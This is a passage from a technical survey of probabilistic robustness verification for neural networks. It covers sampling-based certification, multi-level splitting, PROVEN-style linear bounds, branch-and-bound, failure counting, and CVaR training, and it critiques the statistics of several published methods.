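| $p(x)<10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 6 billion | $1.5\times10^{18}$ |

The gap between the exact upper limit and Hoeffding's is smaller when failures are more common. After 20 failures in 1,000 draws, the limits are about 2.9% and 5.9%.

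Mu and Lim recommend the exact test over the Agresti–Coull interval, a common approximation that they say can wrongly certify a network when samples are small. Their example is 2 failures in 30 draws with a tolerance of 1%. The approximate interval starts at 1.53%, so it lies wholly above the tolerance and is evidence against the network, although Mu and Lim read it as grounds for certification. The exact test also gives evidence against the network, since two or more failures would occur only 3.6% of the time if the violation probability were 1%. When there are no failures, the approximation is too cautious. At $\delta=10^{-10}$ it needs about $49/\rho$ draws, while the exact rule needs $23/\rho$.

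### Stopping early

These rules assume that the tester fixes $n$ in advance. Suppose instead that a tester wants 2,995 clean draws in a row and restarts the count after every failure. A network with a violation probability of 0.2%, twice the limit, has only a 0.25% chance of passing on each attempt, but it will eventually pass, after about 200,000 draws on average. Recomputing a confidence limit after every draw and stopping as soon as it looks good enough causes the same problem in a milder form.

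Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, avoid it with a margin that holds at whatever point the program stops:

$$\varepsilon(n)=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1}n+1)+\ln(24/\delta)/1.8}{n}}.$$

The program certifies the input once $\hat p+\varepsilon(n)\le\rho$, rejects it once $\hat p-\varepsilon(n)>\rho$, and otherwise keeps drawing samples. This can take a very long time if the true violation probability is close to $\rho$, so in one experiment the program stopped without a decision after 10,000 draws.

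With $\rho=5\%$ and $\delta=10^{-10}$, the program needs only about 20 draws to reject an input that fails under every perturbation, but about 6,900 to certify one that never fails. The exact rule would certify the same input with a fixed sample of 449. The margin shrinks with $\sqrt n$, as Hoeffding's does, so strict tolerances require far more draws. At $\rho=0.1\%$ and 95% confidence, the program needs about 6.5 million clean draws instead of 2,995. A tester who wants some freedom to stop early can use fewer draws by planning a few checks in advance and applying the exact rule at each, with $\delta/2$ for the first, $\delta/4$ for the second and so on.

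Zhang and colleagues tested networks under rotation, blurring and changes of colour. For one ResNet on ImageNet, they certified 57.8% of 500 photographs under rotation, meaning that at most 5% of random rotations of each certified photograph count as failures. A perturbation counts as a failure if it moves any class's confidence by at least half the gap between the top two classes, even if the predicted class stays the same. For example, changing the confidences of two classes from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2 counts as a failure, although it makes the prediction more secure.

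PRoA was also compared with SRC, an earlier sampling method, on 500 CIFAR-10 images under changes in brightness and contrast. SRC reached no verdict on 82 images, 80 of which PRoA decided. But on 68 others, one method certified the image and the other did not. With $\delta=10^{-10}$, chance cannot plausibly explain so many disagreements, so the two methods probably do not test quite the same condition.

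*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that also returns yes or no from samples, and tests it on 38 networks with between 3,000 and 50 million hidden units. ERAN, a formal verifier used to prove that there are no failures at all, was inconclusive for the larger networks and perturbations, while PROVERO gave results for all 11 perturbation sizes in a comparable time. A "yes" from PROVERO guarantees less than a proof, because it allows a small share of failures and has a small probability of being wrong.

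### Multi-level splitting for rare failures

Plain sampling ignores how close each perturbation came to failing. Multi-level splitting, which Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described in 1951 for particles passing through a barrier, makes use of this information. Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. The score is their property function $s(x')$, which stays negative until the prediction changes. In their standard setting, the program works as follows:

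1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and compute the score of each.
2. Find the level $L_1$ that only the top tenth of the scores reach.
3. Discard the other nine tenths, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 perturbations again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, and undo any step that leaves the perturbation ball or takes the score below $L_1$. The copies spread out over the region where the score is at least $L_1$.
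5. Find the level $L_2$ that the top tenth of the new scores reach, and continue in the same way until the level reaches zero.

The violation probability is the product of the shares that survive at each level:

$$p(x)=\Pr[s\ge L_1]\cdot\Pr[s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1]\cdots\Pr[s\ge 0\mid s\ge L_{K-1}].$$

Every factor except the last is one tenth. If the program passes six such levels and 30% of the perturbations then fail, the estimate is $0.1^6\times0.3=3\times10^{-7}$.

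No single factor is small, so 10,000 perturbations are enough to estimate each one to within about 3%. If the copies at each level were as good as independent draws, splitting would estimate $p(x)=10^{-9}$ with an error of about 9%, using about 80 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need about 120 billion runs for the same accuracy. Plain sampling is more efficient when failures are common. At $p(x)=10^{-3}$, it needs fewer than 400,000 runs to match the accuracy that splitting reaches with about 20 million.

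If there are no failures, the level never reaches zero and the program would run forever, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. In one experiment the minimum was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. A reported zero doesn't rule out failures, because in 3,072 dimensions even a large ball of them can have a probability far below this minimum.

The best test of splitting used 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 had counterexamples and 328 did not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, typically in about 3 seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about 3 minutes per property and missed the 8 rarest kinds of failure.

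Webb and colleagues had no known failure rates for image networks, so they compared their splitting estimates with plain sampling. The two methods agreed for small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for a network of 2 million parameters on CIFAR-100. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate on the CIFAR-100 network. This comparison is possible only at radii where failures are common enough for plain sampling to find them. For rarer failures, the evidence is that the estimates fell smoothly as the radius shrank and stabilized as the number of random steps grew. CIFAR-10 images needed more steps than MNIST digits, which have about a quarter as many pixel values.

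Karim Tit, Teddy Furon and Mathias Rousset applied a later version, called the "last particle" method, to neural networks in 2021. It keeps $N$ perturbations and at each step discards only the one with the lowest score, replacing it with a copy of another that it then moves at random. If all $N$ scores are above zero after $K$ steps, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\left(1-\frac1N\right)^{K}.$$

With perfect moves, $K$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $N\ln(1/p)$. This distribution gives exact confidence limits for any $N$, and lets the tester stop as soon as $K$ is large enough to show that the violation probability is below a chosen threshold. For $N=1{,}000$ and $p=10^{-9}$, the method takes about 20,700 steps and has a relative error of 14%.

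Both versions can miss failures in an isolated region, because they move towards higher scores. Suppose the score rises towards one side of the perturbation ball but stays below zero there. The only failures are on the other side, in a small region that has a probability of one in a million and is surrounded by low scores. The chance that any of the first 10,000 perturbations lands in this region is 1%. If none does, all the copies gather on the wrong side as the level rises. Small steps cannot take them across the low scores in between, so the program eventually reports zero.

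Repeating the run does not reliably reveal the mistake. Webb and colleagues based their error bars on 30 runs, and in this example there is a 74% chance that all 30 would miss the failures. Plain sampling with 3 million draws would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A cautious tester can therefore run both methods, and trust splitting for the rarer failures only to the extent that there is reason to believe the score guides samples toward them.

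### Averages over inputs

Sampling can also cover the data distribution, if the tester can draw inputs from it. Suppose the tester wants to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of inputs have a violation probability above 1%. One design draws 314 inputs and tests 299 perturbations of each, for almost 94,000 tests. Another draws 29,956 inputs and tests one perturbation of each. If the second design finds no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the average violation probability is below 0.01%, and the claim follows by Markov's inequality. The second design takes fewer runs of the network but almost a hundred times as many inputs.

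Whether to test more perturbations per input or more inputs depends on how the failures are distributed. Wang, Webb and Rainforth found that a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images had many inputs on which some perturbations caused failures and others did not. For an adversarially trained network, nearly all inputs had a violation probability close to 0 or 1. A few perturbations per input are then enough to tell the two groups apart, and further effort is better spent on new inputs.

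Mu and Lim estimate tower robustness, the average share of perturbations that the network classifies correctly, by way of a threshold. They apply the exact test to every test image, with tolerance $\rho$ and error rate $\delta$, and record the share $q$ of images that pass. Their lower bound is

$$1-a\ >\ (1-\rho)\,\frac{q-\delta}{1+\delta}.$$

With the default settings of $\rho=\delta=10\%$, this bound cannot exceed 73.6%, even if every image passes. This limit is partly due to a sign error in the derivation. The denominator should be $1-\delta$, which would raise the maximum to 90%. The published bound is still valid, but looser than it needs to be. Smaller values of $\rho$ and $\delta$ also raise the maximum. The highest figure on CIFAR-10 was just over 90.6%, for a network trained with conditional value at risk, and the next was slightly above 80%, for adversarial training.

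Tower robustness is an average, so it can be estimated more simply by perturbing each of the 10,000 test images once and counting the errors. At the rate that Robey and colleagues found for ordinary training, 869 images would fail, and the exact 95% upper limit on the average failure rate would be about 9.2%, within half a percentage point of the observed rate. This calculation needs no tolerance, and it allows for chance in the choice of test images, whereas Mu and Lim's formula treats $q$ as exact.

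### Estimates that assume a bell curve

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) computes an average failure probability for each class. For each of 100 images of a class, it samples perturbations, records the network's confidence in wrong classes, and fits a normal distribution to these values. It then calculates the probability of a failure from the tail of the fitted distribution, and averages the results over the images that the network classifies correctly.

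The fitted curve can yield tiny probabilities from few samples. Suppose 1,000 perturbations give the wrong class an average confidence of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a failure requires 0.5. That threshold is eight standard deviations above the average, so the normal distribution gives a violation probability of about $6\times10^{-16}$. For the same data, the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of 0.3%, and the extra precision comes from assuming a normal distribution. If a separate cluster of perturbations, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, raised the wrong class's confidence to 0.9, the sample would probably contain none of them and the fitted curve would not change. Levy and colleagues check the assumption with an Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails but cannot check them beyond the range of the samples.

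On a CIFAR-10 network with 93.7% accuracy, the scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. The error margin was 5%, more than ten times the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so the scores don't reliably rank the classes. The aeroplane pictures were also less varied, because Levy and colleagues concentrated on one airliner, the Airbus A320-200.

Levy and colleagues put the chance that a score is off by more than the margin at less than 0.16% for every class. This figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires fixed limits that the values can never exceed. They set the limits at five standard deviations on either side of the observed scores, but the only limits known for certain are 0 and 1. With those limits and a margin of 5%, 100 images give no useful bound, and 95% confidence would require 738 images per class.

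A newer method measures the size of the errors instead of counting failures. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add Gaussian noise to every test input, compute the network's mean squared error over the whole test set, and repeat this many times. They report the value that the error stays below in 95% of the repetitions. This suits networks that predict quantities, for which there may be no natural definition of failure. But because the mean squared error is an average, it can be small even when a few inputs have very large errors.

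Levene and Harris plot this value, divided by the error without noise, against the noise level for networks trained on five datasets. For a network that predicts cancer deaths from the calendar year, the error doubles when the noise reaches 0.05 standard deviations of the input. On MNIST it doubles at 0.15, and for a network that diagnoses heart disease it has not quite doubled at 1. Yet their overall index ranks the cancer-deaths network as the most robust of the five, and the heart-disease network fourth. The index rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1, so it measures how early each curve rises relative to its own maximum. The fitted maximum for the cancer-deaths network is 242 times the original error, so the noise level at which the error doubles is a better guide to robustness than the index.

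### One sample for every threshold

The zero-failure rule also applies when sampling inputs instead of perturbations. If 299 random inputs are all locally robust with radius $r$, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of all inputs lack this robustness. This holds only if the tester chose $r$ beforehand. A tester who sees the results and then picks the largest radius at which all 299 passed has had many chances to get a good result by luck. The problem gets worse if the requirement also has a confidence threshold $\kappa$, as the relaxed versions of global robustness do.

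Blohm and colleagues solved this by reducing each sampled input to two numbers, the distance to its nearest failure and the network's prediction confidence. Each input becomes a point in a plane, however many pixels it has. For a given $r$ and $\kappa$, an input violates the requirement exactly when its distance is below $r$ and its confidence is at least $\kappa$, so the violating inputs are the points in one corner of the plane. Changing $r$ or $\kappa$ moves this corner without changing its shape.

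The set of all such corners has VC dimension 2, because a corner can pick out any subset of two suitably placed points but not of any three. Learning theory then gives a sample size at which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every corner that holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the inputs contains at least one sampled point:

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\alpha\ln 2}\left(\ln\frac1\delta+2\ln(2n)-\ln\!\left(1-e^{-n\alpha/8}\right)\right).$$

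If a corner contains no sampled point, its share must be below $\alpha$. This holds for all thresholds at once, so the tester can choose $r$ and $\kappa$ after seeing the data. Since $n$ appears on both sides of the inequality, a computer has to find the smallest solution by trial. For $\alpha=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the smallest $n$ is 6,315, about 21 times the 299 inputs needed for one fixed pair of thresholds.

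The formula overestimates the number of inputs needed. About 1,700 are enough, as one can show by dividing the confidence scale into 200 strips that each hold 0.5% of the inputs and applying the zero-failure rule to one corner per strip.

The share $\alpha$ refers to all inputs, but users often want the failure rate among confident predictions only. If at least a share $p_{\min}$ of inputs reach confidence $\kappa$, that rate is below $\alpha/p_{\min}$. Blohm and colleagues estimate $p_{\min}$ from the same sample and split $\delta$ between the two estimates, which raises the sample size in the example from 6,315 to about 6,530 inputs. For each $\kappa$, they then report the shortest distance to a failure among sampled inputs with confidence of at least $\kappa$. A single fragile input with a confidence of 0.99 therefore lowers the reported distance for every threshold up to 0.99.

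The reported radii form a staircase, and the guarantee is weaker for someone who looks up the radius for each new input at that input's own confidence. The inputs below the staircase fall into several corners, one for each step, so their total share can reach $\alpha$ times the number of steps. The experiments had between 3 and 60 steps. With $\alpha=10^{-4}$, at most 0.6% of inputs fall below the staircase even when it has 60 steps.

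Blohm and colleagues tried the method on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 39,000 to 9.5 million parameters, half of them adversarially trained. With projected gradient descent as the local check, they used 989,534 samples per run, enough to guarantee that fewer than 1% of confident predictions would be exceptions. In 211 of 230 runs, results on 10,000 new test images were consistent with this guarantee. In the worst of the other runs, 1.7% of confident predictions were exceptions. Most of the inconsistent runs came from a few splits of the data, which suggests that the samples did not quite represent the test images.

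The sampling method makes this likely. The experiment produced its roughly one million samples by adding Gaussian noise to images held back from training. For CIFAR-10, 10,000 images supplied about 99 samples each. The guarantee therefore applies to noisy copies of those particular images. By the same formula, 10,000 independent images would justify an $\alpha$ of about 0.7%, not the experiment's 0.01%. Divided by the $p_{\min}$ of 1%, that $\alpha$ would allow exceptions to make up as much as 72% of confident predictions.

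A further theorem of theirs shows how sensitive the result is to such differences. If the probabilities of any event under the sampled and the real distribution differ by at most $\Lambda$, the failure rate among confident predictions is below

$$\frac{\alpha+\Lambda}{p_{\min}-\Lambda}.$$

With the settings above, a difference of only 0.1 percentage points raises the limit from 1% to 12%. If $\Lambda$ reaches $p_{\min}$, there is no longer any guarantee.

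### When an attack does the local check

The method needs the distance from each sampled input to its nearest failure. An exact verifier can compute this, but Blohm and colleagues found the one they tried, Marabou, too slow for repeated experiments. They used two approximations instead. The program auto_LiRPA computes a radius within which there is certainly no failure, but this radius may be much smaller than the true distance. Projected gradient descent finds an actual failure, which may be farther from the input than the nearest one.

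With auto_LiRPA, the final statement that most confident inputs have no failure within the reported radius is true but pessimistic. With projected gradient descent, the statistics show only that this attack, run with these settings, finds no failure within that radius for most confident inputs. A larger sample does not help, because it repeats the same weak check on more inputs. The comparison with test images does not help either, because it used the same kind of local check, and if the attack misses failures in the sample, it will probably miss them in the test set too.

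The sound check is also slower. On an MNIST network with 1.7 million parameters, auto_LiRPA took about four hours to process 31,635 samples. Projected gradient descent processed 989,534 samples in under an hour for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 9.5 million parameters, and in about five hours for an adversarially trained one.

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is also limited to one attack, but its result does not depend on a single choice of that attack's settings. An attack such as projected gradient descent has a step size and a number of steps, and choosing them badly will make the network look safer than it is. For each setting, the adversarial risk is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly before the attack but incorrectly after it. The network counts as safe if this risk is at most $\alpha$ for every setting on a finite list.

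The test starts by assuming that at least one setting has a risk above $\alpha$. For each setting, the program computes a p-value, the probability of seeing so few successful attacks if the risk were above $\alpha$. It declares the network safe only if the largest p-value is at most $\delta$.

The program can test many settings without the usual correction for the extra chances of error, because it declares the network safe only if every setting has a small p-value. Suppose the network is unsafe because one setting has a risk above $\alpha$. That setting gets a small p-value with probability at most $\delta$, so the probability of wrongly declaring the network safe is also at most $\delta$, and testing more settings cannot increase it.

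Running the attack with every setting would take too long, so Feng and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the p-values computed so far to choose the next setting. The search might miss the largest p-value, so they also prove that the guarantee holds if the test is slightly stricter. In their experiments with four attacks, vision transformers were generally more robust than ResNets, and large models more robust than small ones. Each result covers a single attack at a fixed radius, so a network that passes the test with projected gradient descent may still fail it with a different attack.

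## Formal analysis: bounding the share of failures from the network's weights

Random testing can miss a small cluster of failures, however many perturbations the tester draws. Anyone who has the network's weights can instead calculate limits on its output over a whole region, including untested perturbations. This can show that the violation probability $p(x)$ is below one in a billion without billions of test runs. The calculation can also give a sound bound, which is certain to hold rather than holding with 95% or 99% confidence. But the calculation gets harder as the network grows, and its bounds may be far from the true values.

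### Two linear functions around the output

Let $g(x')$ be the margin by which the original class beats one rival class at the perturbed input $x'$. Worst-case verifiers such as CROWN compute two linear functions that enclose it at every $x'$ within radius $r$:

$$g_L(x')\le g(x')\le g_U(x').$$

If $g_L$ is positive throughout the ball, the rival never wins. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used the same two functions to bound the probability that the rival wins. The margin can be negative only where $g_L$ is negative, so the probability that $g_L$ is negative is an upper bound. The probability that $g_U$ is negative is a lower bound. Adding the upper bounds for all rivals gives an upper bound on $p(x)$.

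A network with two inputs and one ReLU shows how this works. Suppose the original input is $(0,0)$, each coordinate changes independently and uniformly by up to 1, and the margin is

$$g(x')=1.8-\max(0,\,x'_1+x'_2).$$

The network fails when $x'_1+x'_2$ exceeds 1.8. These points form a small triangle in one corner of the square of perturbations, with 0.5% of its area. A verifier does not know this, but it can work out that the sum lies between −2 and 2. On that range, the ReLU is never above the straight line $1+(x'_1+x'_2)/2$ and never below $x'_1+x'_2$, so

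$$0.8-\frac{x'_1+x'_2}{2}\ \le\ g(x')\ \le\ 1.8-(x'_1+x'_2).$$

The lower function is negative when the sum exceeds 1.6, which happens for 2% of perturbations. The upper function is negative for 0.5%. This proves, without any test runs, that $p(x)$ is between 0.5% and 2%.

With hundreds of inputs, the exact distribution of a weighted sum is hard to compute, so Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. If $A$ is the list of coefficients of $g_L$, and $\mu>0$ is its value at the original input, the bound for one rival is

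$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2r^2\|A\|_2^2}\right).$$

In the example this is $e^{-0.64}$, or 53%, which is far worse than 2%. The inequality is more useful with many inputs, because random changes partly cancel. For 784 coefficients of equal size, the worst perturbation lowers $g_L$ by $28\,r\|A\|_2$, but all except 0.01% of random perturbations lower it by less than $4.3\,r\|A\|_2$. If $g_L$ stayed the same as $r$ grew, allowing 0.01% of perturbations to fail would therefore permit a radius 6.5 times as large.

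In the experiments, the certified radius of ReLU networks grew by between 1.6% and 78.9%. The largest gain, from 0.027 to 0.049, was for an MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer. For a CIFAR-10 network with about 10,000 neurons, the better of two versions raised the radius from 0.00228 to 0.00264, which is still only about two thirds of one brightness level. Even when Weng and colleagues allowed 95% of perturbations to fail, this radius rose only to 0.00265, so looseness in the linear functions must have set the limit. These functions have to enclose the output over the whole ball, and they get looser as the ball grows.

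The 99.99% in these results is a share of perturbations, although the paper calls it "confidence". The bound is sound for noise that stays within $r$ and changes each pixel independently and symmetrically. The paper also covers Gaussian noise, including noise correlated between pixels, but Gaussian noise can leave the ball, and the linear functions need not hold outside it. Weng and colleagues propose a standard deviation of at most a third of the radius, so that 99.7% of the noise stays inside. That percentage is right for one pixel, but at a third of the radius, 784 independent pixels all stay inside only 12% of the time. At a sixth of the radius, the chance that any pixel leaves is about 1.5 in a million, which one can add to the bound.

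### How much the linear functions give away

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, measured what PROVEN loses by comparing it with a zero-failure test, in which no sampled perturbation may have a negative margin. Their formula for the number of draws is

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\rho}\left(\ln\frac1\delta+1\right).$$

For $\rho=0.1\%$ and 99.999% confidence, it requires about 25,000 draws, while the exact rule requires 11,500.

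On five ReLU networks for MNIST, the sampled radii at $\rho=0.1\%$ were between 620% and 4,315% larger than PROVEN's. For the largest network, sampling certified a radius of 0.569 in 535 seconds, while PROVEN certified 0.0129 in 67 seconds. Each result covers a single randomly chosen wrong class, so the radius for avoiding every wrong class may be smaller.

A second experiment used linear classifiers, for which PROVEN's enclosing functions are exact, and the sampled radii were only about 1.6 times as large as PROVEN's. Hoeffding's inequality therefore seems to explain a small part of the 44-fold gap on the largest network, and the linear enclosing functions seem to explain the rest. PROVEN's radius is certain, but the sampled radius has a small chance of being wrong. Testing several radii in turn during the search raises that chance slightly.

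*Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (2020), by the same authors, extends the method to also find, from one set of samples, a region that contains the network's output with high probability. This is useful when the network is a controller, because its user may want to know where the outputs fall as well as whether they are safe.

### Splitting the region of inputs

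Linear functions enclose the output more tightly on a small region than on a large one. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, therefore divide the inputs into boxes and bound the output on each box separately. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the whole box is safe. If the upper bound is negative, the whole box is unsafe. Otherwise the program splits the box and tries again, starting with the boxes that have the highest probability. At every stage,

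$$\Pr[\text{unsafe boxes}]\ \le\ p(x)\ \le\ 1-\Pr[\text{safe boxes}].$$

In the two-input example, the bracket narrows as follows when every undecided box is halved in both directions:

| Side of the smallest boxes | Lower bound on $p(x)$ | Upper bound on $p(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 1/4 | 0% | 1.56% |
| 1/8 | 0% | 1.17% |
| 1/16 | 0.29% | 0.98% |
| 1/32 | 0.37% | 0.68% |

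A user who accepts a 1% failure rate can stop at boxes of side 1/16. Boetius and colleagues prove that, with suitable rules for choosing and splitting boxes, the program eventually reaches a verdict unless the probability equals the limit or ties have a nonzero probability. The program can also compare probabilities, for example to prove that a network that screens job applicants accepts people from a disadvantaged group at least 80% as often as others.

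The program took 21 seconds on average on a robustness benchmark built from ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. SpaceScanner, an earlier sound method, took 33 minutes.

The number of inputs is a bigger obstacle than these times suggest. Halving every side of a box produces 4 boxes for two inputs, 32 for five, and $2^{3072}$ for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs. The program splits only one side at a time and only where necessary, but it can skip few splits when the decision boundary depends on thousands of pixels.

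Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, studied the same task as counting how many inputs on a finite grid break the requirement. Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether each box contains a failure and whether it contains a success, and splits the box only if it contains both. In their two-input example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points fail, or 87.7%.

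They proved that this problem is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting solutions, while NP problems involve only deciding whether a solution exists. The proof turns a logical formula into a network so that each way of making the formula true corresponds to exactly one failing input. Counting failures is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of such formulas. The result concerns the hardest cases and does not show which networks are hard in practice.

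Exact counting took 3.3 to 3.9 hours with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and did not finish in 24 hours with five or ten inputs. Marzari and colleagues also offer an approximate method, CountingProVe. It repeatedly cuts the region so that about half of the known failures lie on each side, and keeps one side at random, until the region is small enough to count its failures exactly. It then scales the count back up and reduces it slightly for safety. Poor cuts make the estimate less precise, but on average it is still below the true failure rate. Markov's inequality then limits the chance of an overestimate, and taking the lowest of 350 runs reduces that chance to 0.8%. The same procedure applied to successes gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The paper gives 99% confidence for the two bounds together, but each has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, so the argument supports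 98.4%.

For one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe bounded the failure rate between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours. Fewer than 2,000 uniform random inputs would give an interval of about that width with 99% confidence, and running a 300-neuron network on them takes a fraction of a second. Approximate counting might be worth the extra computing time when failures are too rare to find by sampling, but all the failure rates in the published comparison are large enough for plain sampling.

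*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) proposes using grids to approximate the probability density of the inputs as it passes through the network.

### Proof first, then samples

The algorithm that Mangal and colleagues outlined in 2019 for pairs of real inputs uses formal analysis to decide where to sample. It joins two copies of the network and works backwards from the outputs that break the requirement to the pairs of inputs that could produce them. Finding exactly those pairs would take too much computation, so the algorithm computes a set of polyhedra (regions with flat sides) that is guaranteed to contain every violating pair, along with some harmless ones. It then uses importance sampling, which here means drawing pairs from inside the polyhedra, discarding those more than $r$ apart, and weighting the violations by how likely they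 are under the data distribution.

Suppose violating pairs have a probability of one in a million and the polyhedra a probability of five in a million. About one in five samples drawn from the polyhedra will then be a violation, so 1,000 samples are enough to estimate the total probability of violation to within about 6%. Plain sampling would need 250 million pairs for the same accuracy. Multi-level splitting can miss an isolated cluster of failures, but the polyhedra are certain to contain it. The final estimate is still statistical because it comes from samples.

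The definition concerns the share of violations among close pairs, so one also has to divide by the probability that a random pair is close. The published pseudocode omits this step, and that probability is tiny for photographs.

The 2019 paper contains no experiments. In 2020, Mangal, Nori, Orso and Kartik Sarangmath followed it with PROLIP, an algorithm that analyses one box of inputs at a time. For each box, PROLIP computes a lower bound on the box's probability under a generative model and an upper bound on how fast the network's output can change inside the box. They implemented this step but only sketched the search for enough boxes to prove the requirement for a whole network.

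### Linear functions from sampled ranges

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) combines the two kinds of evidence in the opposite order. A verifier needs to know the range of a ReLU's inputs to enclose the ReLU between straight lines. Ordinary methods overestimate this range, and the errors build up from layer to layer. PT-LiRPA, the paper's method, runs the network on random perturbations, records the lowest and highest value at each neuron, and widens this range by a margin from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. It then computes the linear functions as usual.

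In a small example with two inputs and four ReLUs, the output's true range is −33 to 18.9. Plain interval arithmetic gives −56 to 32, and CROWN gives −42 to 24.3. CROWN with ranges from 10,000 samples gives −34.9 to 24.3, which removes about four fifths of CROWN's error at the lower end and none at the upper end.

On seven larger networks, PT-LiRPA's certified radius was between 1.004 and 3.31 times PROVEN's. The largest ratio was for the CIFAR-10 network with about 10,000 neurons, where the radius rose from 0.00264 to 0.00874 (just over two brightness levels). These ratios are approximate because the PROVEN figures come from the older paper, which averaged over its own ten images. The guarantees also differ, since PROVEN allows 0.01% of perturbations to fail, while PT-LiRPA is meant to show with at least 99% confidence that none do.

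The first of two reasons to doubt that 99% is that random perturbations rarely come near a neuron's extreme values. For a first-layer neuron with equal weights on 784 pixels, the largest of 350,000 random deviations is typically about a tenth of the largest possible one, so the statistical margin has to cover the other nine tenths. Underestimating a neuron's range need not invalidate the result, because the last step of the calculation still takes the worst case over the whole ball. On an MNIST image, an exact solver confirmed that PT-LiRPA's bounds contained the true range of all ten outputs.

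The other problem is the number of neurons. If each end of a neuron's range is wrong with probability at most $q$, the theorem gives an overall confidence of $1-2mq$ for $m$ neurons. With 1,024 neurons, 99% confidence requires $q$ to be below five in a million. Marzari and colleagues state that their comparison met this condition. But in a separate test on one of the same networks, the sampled ranges gave looser bounds than ordinary verification once $q$ fell below about 0.5%. It is hard to see how sampled ranges could have enlarged the certified radius at a much smaller $q$, so the stated confidence may apply to each neuron separately.

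The practical benefit was clearest on problems from an international verification competition. On 24 image problems with a deep network, the ordinary verifier took 24 minutes, proving 15 safe, finding failures in 3 and leaving 6 undecided. With sampled ranges, it took 7 minutes and declared all six undecided problems safe. On a problem set whose networks have 45,000 neurons, the number undecided fell from 2 of 72 to none. It is unknown whether these extra verdicts are right, because no exact answers exist to check them against.

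A weaker version of PT-LiRPA leaves out the statistical margin and claims only that the bounds hold for, say, 99.9% of perturbations. For a claim about the same share, the zero-failure rule needs about 4,600 test runs at 99% confidence and no linear functions.

### Certain bounds and the distributions they need

| Method | Kind of guarantee | What it needs from the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| PROVEN, bounded noise | Sound | Independent, symmetric changes within $r$ |
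| Sampling the margin | Statistical | Any distribution the tester can sample |
| Branch and bound | Sound, apart from rounding | A formula for the probability of any box |
| Exact counting | Exact on the chosen grid | Uniform |
| CountingProVe | Statistical | Uniform |
| Mangal and colleagues' algorithm | Statistical | A known distribution over inputs |
| PT-LiRPA | Statistical, with an assumption about extreme values | Uniform samples within $r$ |

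Branch and bound can handle some distributions that have no formula for the probability of a box. For correlated Gaussian noise, Boetius and colleagues add a linear layer in front of the network to turn independent noise into correlated noise, and split the independent inputs instead. They do not account for floating-point rounding errors, which could matter for a claimed probability of one in a billion.

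A finished set of boxes also remains valid when the distribution changes, because whether a box is safe depends only on the network. Only the boxes' probabilities need recalculating. In the two-input example, suppose the two coordinates always change by the same amount, as they might when an image gets brighter. The boxes of side 1/32 then bound $p(x)$ between 4.7% and 6.25%. The true value is 5%, ten times the failure rate under independent noise.

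## Training experiments: which methods make most perturbations harmless

Sampling and formal analysis measure how often a trained network fails, but making failures rarer requires training the network differently. Several methods are designed as a compromise between ordinary and adversarial training. Published results differ on which method works best, largely because the experiments count different images.

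### From the average loss to the worst loss

Each random perturbation $\delta$ of a training image gives the network some loss $L(\delta)$. A training objective turns all these losses into one number to minimise. The plain average, $\mathbb{E}[L]$, leads to noise training, in which the program adds fresh random noise to an image every time it uses it. Adversarial training takes the maximum. Robey and colleagues discuss two earlier compromises, the $L^q$ loss and the tilted loss:

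$$\big(\mathbb{E}[L^q]\big)^{1/q}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1t\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tL}\big].$$

The $L^q$ loss and the tilted loss both give more weight to large losses as $q$ or $t$ grows, and in the limit they equal the largest loss (ignoring perturbations with probability zero). But neither $q$ nor $t$ corresponds to a share of perturbations that may fail. The $L^q$ loss is also hard to compute during training, and the gradient of the tilted loss becomes unstable for large $t$.

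Robey and colleagues instead aim to minimise the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$. Like the thresholded definition, this objective ignores the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations. It is hard to minimise directly, so they replace it with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$. The average of the worst losses cannot be below the smallest of them, so CVaR is an upper bound on the original objective, and it is the tightest convex one.

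Suppose 90% of an image's perturbations give a loss of 0.1, 9% give a loss of 1 and 1% give a loss of 5. The objectives then have these values:

| Objective | Value |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.23 |
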